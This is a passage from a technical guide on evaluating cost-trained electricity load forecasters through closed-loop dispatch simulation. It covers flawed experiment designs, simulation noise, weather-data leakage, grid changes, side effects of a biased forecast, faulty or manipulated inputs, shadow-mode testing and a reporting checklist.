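Manoharan reports a mistake in one of his earlier designs. He wanted to measure the value of modelling the links between zones, but he trained a forecaster on the cost of the commitment rule described earlier, which ignores those links. The rule subtracts a safety margin from each zone's mean, and the margin depends only on that zone's standard deviation. Suppose two zones each have a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW, and the margin is one standard deviation. The operator counts on 80 MW from each zone, or 160 MW in total, whatever the correlation between them. But the standard deviation of their combined output is 28 MW if the errors are independent and 39 MW if their correlation is 0.9.

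The gradient of the loss with respect to the correlation was therefore zero, so training could not learn the correlation. Switching between joint and independent forecasts still changed the cost, but this was because the reserve margin changed. A reader who saw only the costs could easily have attributed the difference to correlation.

To catch this, the evaluator changes only the quantity under test and checks that the schedule can respond. Manoharan's replacement experiment, the scrambling test described earlier, met this condition, and he verified for every test case that only the links between zones differed. The evaluator can also test a deliberately exaggerated effect. In a preliminary test with extreme artificial links between zones, Manoharan found an effect of about 4%, so the small effect in the real data was not simply due to a design that couldn't detect one. Before running the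 real test, he also decided to treat a saving below 1% as too small to matter in practice.

The same mistake is easy to make with simpler simulators. If a simulator schedules each hour separately, its costs don't reflect how well a forecast predicts ramps. If it models the grid as a single bus, its costs don't reflect how well a forecast predicts where load will be high.

### Differences smaller than the noise

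Because of the solver tolerance described earlier, the same forecast can produce different costs in two runs. The evaluator can measure this noise by scoring a forecast twice, changing only the solver's random seed or adding a tenth of a megawatt to the forecast the second time. Any difference in cost is noise, because the two forecasts are practically the same.

If the daily differences between two such runs are independent and have a standard deviation of $5,000, their average over 365 days has a standard error of about $260. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth trained two relaxed versions of progressive hedging on a year of data and found a difference of $398 a day, or 0.02% of cost, but they don't state their solver's tolerance. With a standard error of $260, that difference would be only one and a half standard errors. Repeating the comparison with a tighter tolerance shows how much of the noise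 comes from the solver. If the difference remains but changes sign when the forecast moves by a megawatt, it comes from real jumps in cost, and an operator still can't rely on it.

Random sampling also adds noise. In one of Manoharan's settings, the estimated value of links between zones was 0.06%, 0.52% and 0.39% in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Using only the second run would have overstated the average of the three by more than half.

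Scoring the same baseline in every batch of simulations helps catch larger inconsistencies. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth's results imply that plain averaging costs about $3.65 million a day in their one-month comparison but $1.81 million a day in their one-year comparison. The paper describes only one test procedure, a simulated year, and doesn't explain the difference. The savings within each comparison may still be valid, but dollar amounts from the two can't be combined.

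### Weather the forecaster could not have known

A day-ahead forecaster must use predicted temperatures, but archives of measured temperatures are easier to find. If the evaluator uses measurements for the day being forecast, the test includes information from the future, a mistake known as leakage. The forecast then looks too accurate, and a safety margin tuned to it will be too small.

Suppose a load model's errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW when it knows the actual temperature. Each degree changes load by 50 MW, and temperature forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In real use, the standard deviation of the load errors is √(60² + 100²), or about 117 MW. At the earlier prices of $50 per missing MWh and $5 per surplus MWh:

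| Situation | Margin above the mean (MW) | Expected cost (dollars per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with measured temperatures | 80 | 540 |
| Real use with the margin from that test | 80 | 1,340 |
| Real use with the margin tuned on temperature forecasts | 156 | 1,050 |

The operator pays about two and a half times the cost predicted in the test. Retuning the margin closes less than half of this gap, because the rest comes from the weather.

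Leakage often shows up as accuracy that barely declines at longer forecast horizons, or as low costs on days when the weather forecast was badly wrong. A direct test is to delete everything that became available after the forecasting deadline and run the forecaster again. If the forecast changes or the program fails, the forecaster was using information from after the deadline. This test requires an archive that records when each value became available as well as the hour it describes.

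Recent load and renewable output data need the same care. In his test of links between zones, Manoharan predicted each hour's renewable output from the hour before. This is legitimate for an hour-ahead schedule but would be leakage in a day-ahead test, because the previous hour's output would not yet be known. Load data that the operator corrects weeks later can cause a similar problem if the test uses the corrected values.

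### A forecaster tuned to last year's grid

The best bias depends on which plants are available and what they cost. Suppose an operator has tuned a forecast to prices of $50 for a missing MWh and $5 for a surplus one. New batteries then cut the price of a missing MWh to $10, while the standard deviation of the errors stays at 100 MW.

| Forecast | Cost before the batteries (dollars per hour) | Cost after the batteries (dollars per hour) |
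|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2,194 | 598 |
| Plus 133 MW, tuned to the old prices | 900 | 730 |
| Plus 43 MW, tuned to the new prices | 1,425 | 545 |

The shift that used to cut the cost by more than half now raises it by 22%. Testing on a later year won't reveal this if the simulator keeps the old plants and fuel prices, because only the weather and load will be new. The simulator should use the plants and prices of the test year. Simulating changes the operator already expects, such as the closure of a large plant, is also worthwhile.

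The operator should retrain the tuned forecaster if its advantage over the unbiased forecast shrinks from month to month. Plant closures, new power lines and large changes in fuel prices are also reasons to retrain, even before the advantage shrinks. Until the retrained forecaster passes a new closed-loop test, the operator can use the unbiased forecast with a newly tuned shift.

### A dispatch forecast used for something else

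A load forecast often has several users. Li and colleagues list generation scheduling, market clearing, demand response and storage management. In their comparison, they rate accuracy-based methods highest and decision-focused methods lowest for portability, meaning how easily a forecasting tool transfers from one decision to another.

Suppose an operator adds 133 MW to every hour's forecast and other departments use the result. Over a year, the forecast overstates demand by about 1.17 million MWh, or 2.2% for a system with an average load of 6,000 MW. A planner who treats this as real demand may recommend unneeded capacity. If retailers' provisional bills depend on the forecast, they together pay for about 97,000 MWh a month that their customers didn't use, until the final settlement corrects the bills.

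Dispatch cost doesn't include any of these effects, so the forecast can pass a closed-loop evaluation and still cause problems for its other users. The evaluator should list the forecast's users and report its average error by hour and season. An error that keeps the same sign for months is a problem for anyone who adds up energy over time, even if it saves the dispatcher money.

Adding a statistical loss to the cost during training, as Manoharan did, limits this distortion. The developer can raise the weight on the statistical loss until the validation cost rises by more than the noise. This removes errors that don't save money but keeps any bias that does, so the operator still needs to store an unbiased forecast alongside the dispatch forecast and label both clearly.

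### Faulty and manipulated inputs

Forecasters depend on outside data, such as weather feeds, which can be wrong by accident or through tampering. Xu, Wang and Teng also tested this by scaling the weather inputs to run from 0 to 1 and searching for small changes that would raise dispatch cost the most. A change of 0.01, which is 0.4 degrees if temperatures span 40 degrees, raised the cost from 201.6 to 653.6, and a change of 0.03 raised it to 1,792.1.

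Adversarial training, which includes such altered inputs in the training data, reduced the damage. One version raised the cost with clean inputs by about 9%, to 219.1, but lowered the cost after a change of 0.03 to 1,106.1. A network trained on squared error with altered inputs had a cost of 396.5 with clean inputs and 1,278.4 after the same change.

The main comparison doesn't establish that training on cost makes forecasts more fragile. It has no network trained on squared error with clean inputs alone, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from that of adversarial training. It does show that a cost-trained forecaster can be very sensitive to its inputs, which a test on clean data would miss.

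An evaluator can start with simple faults, such as raising every temperature by one degree, repeating yesterday's weather or removing one data feed, and see whether costs rise gradually or jump. These tests understate what a skilled attacker could do. Li and colleagues cite research in which attacks aimed at operating decisions did more harm than random ones and were harder to notice. A gradient search for harmful input changes is a stronger test, but it may still miss the worst case. Xu and colleagues calculated the exact worst input changes for 15 samples, and these led to higher costs than the changes their gradient search had found.

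A comparison should test all the forecasters with the same faults. The operator can also limit the damage from faults by rejecting implausible weather data and switching to a simpler forecast when an input is missing.

### Running in shadow mode

Before using a new forecaster, the operator can run it in shadow mode. It makes and saves a forecast from live data before each day's deadline, while the operator keeps scheduling from the old forecaster. The next day, the evaluator runs both forecasts through the simulator. The saved forecast can't use information that arrived after the deadline, and late or missing data will cause the same problems as in real use.

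If the daily differences in cost have a standard deviation of $10,000, as in the earlier example, three months of shadow running gives a standard error of about $1,050. A true saving of $2,000 a day would be just under two standard errors, so three months may not be enough to confirm it. But if the historical test predicted a saving of $8,000 a day and shadow running shows almost none, the test was probably flawed. The shadow run should include the season when shortages are most likely.

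Shadow running still relies on the simulator for the new forecaster's costs, so it can't reveal a constraint the simulator is missing. It also can't show how customers and traders would respond to the new forecast. When the operator starts using the forecaster, it is safer to make a small part of the change first and compare actual costs with the simulated ones before making the rest.

### Reporting checklist

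A report on a cost comparison should include:

- the operating cost, regret and unserved MWh for each forecaster and for the baselines described earlier;
- the break-even value of lost load, and results over a range of penalty prices;
- results with and without the worst days, with the dates of those days;
- the simulator's constraints, what it leaves out, and how well it reproduces past operation;
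- the solver tolerance, the difference between repeated runs of the same forecast, and the number of training runs;
- a confidence interval for the difference in daily cost;
- the forecasting deadline, and when each input became available;
- the years of the plants and fuel prices in training and in testing;
- the average error by hour and season, and who else uses the forecast;
- results with faulty inputs, and the length and outcome of any shadow running.
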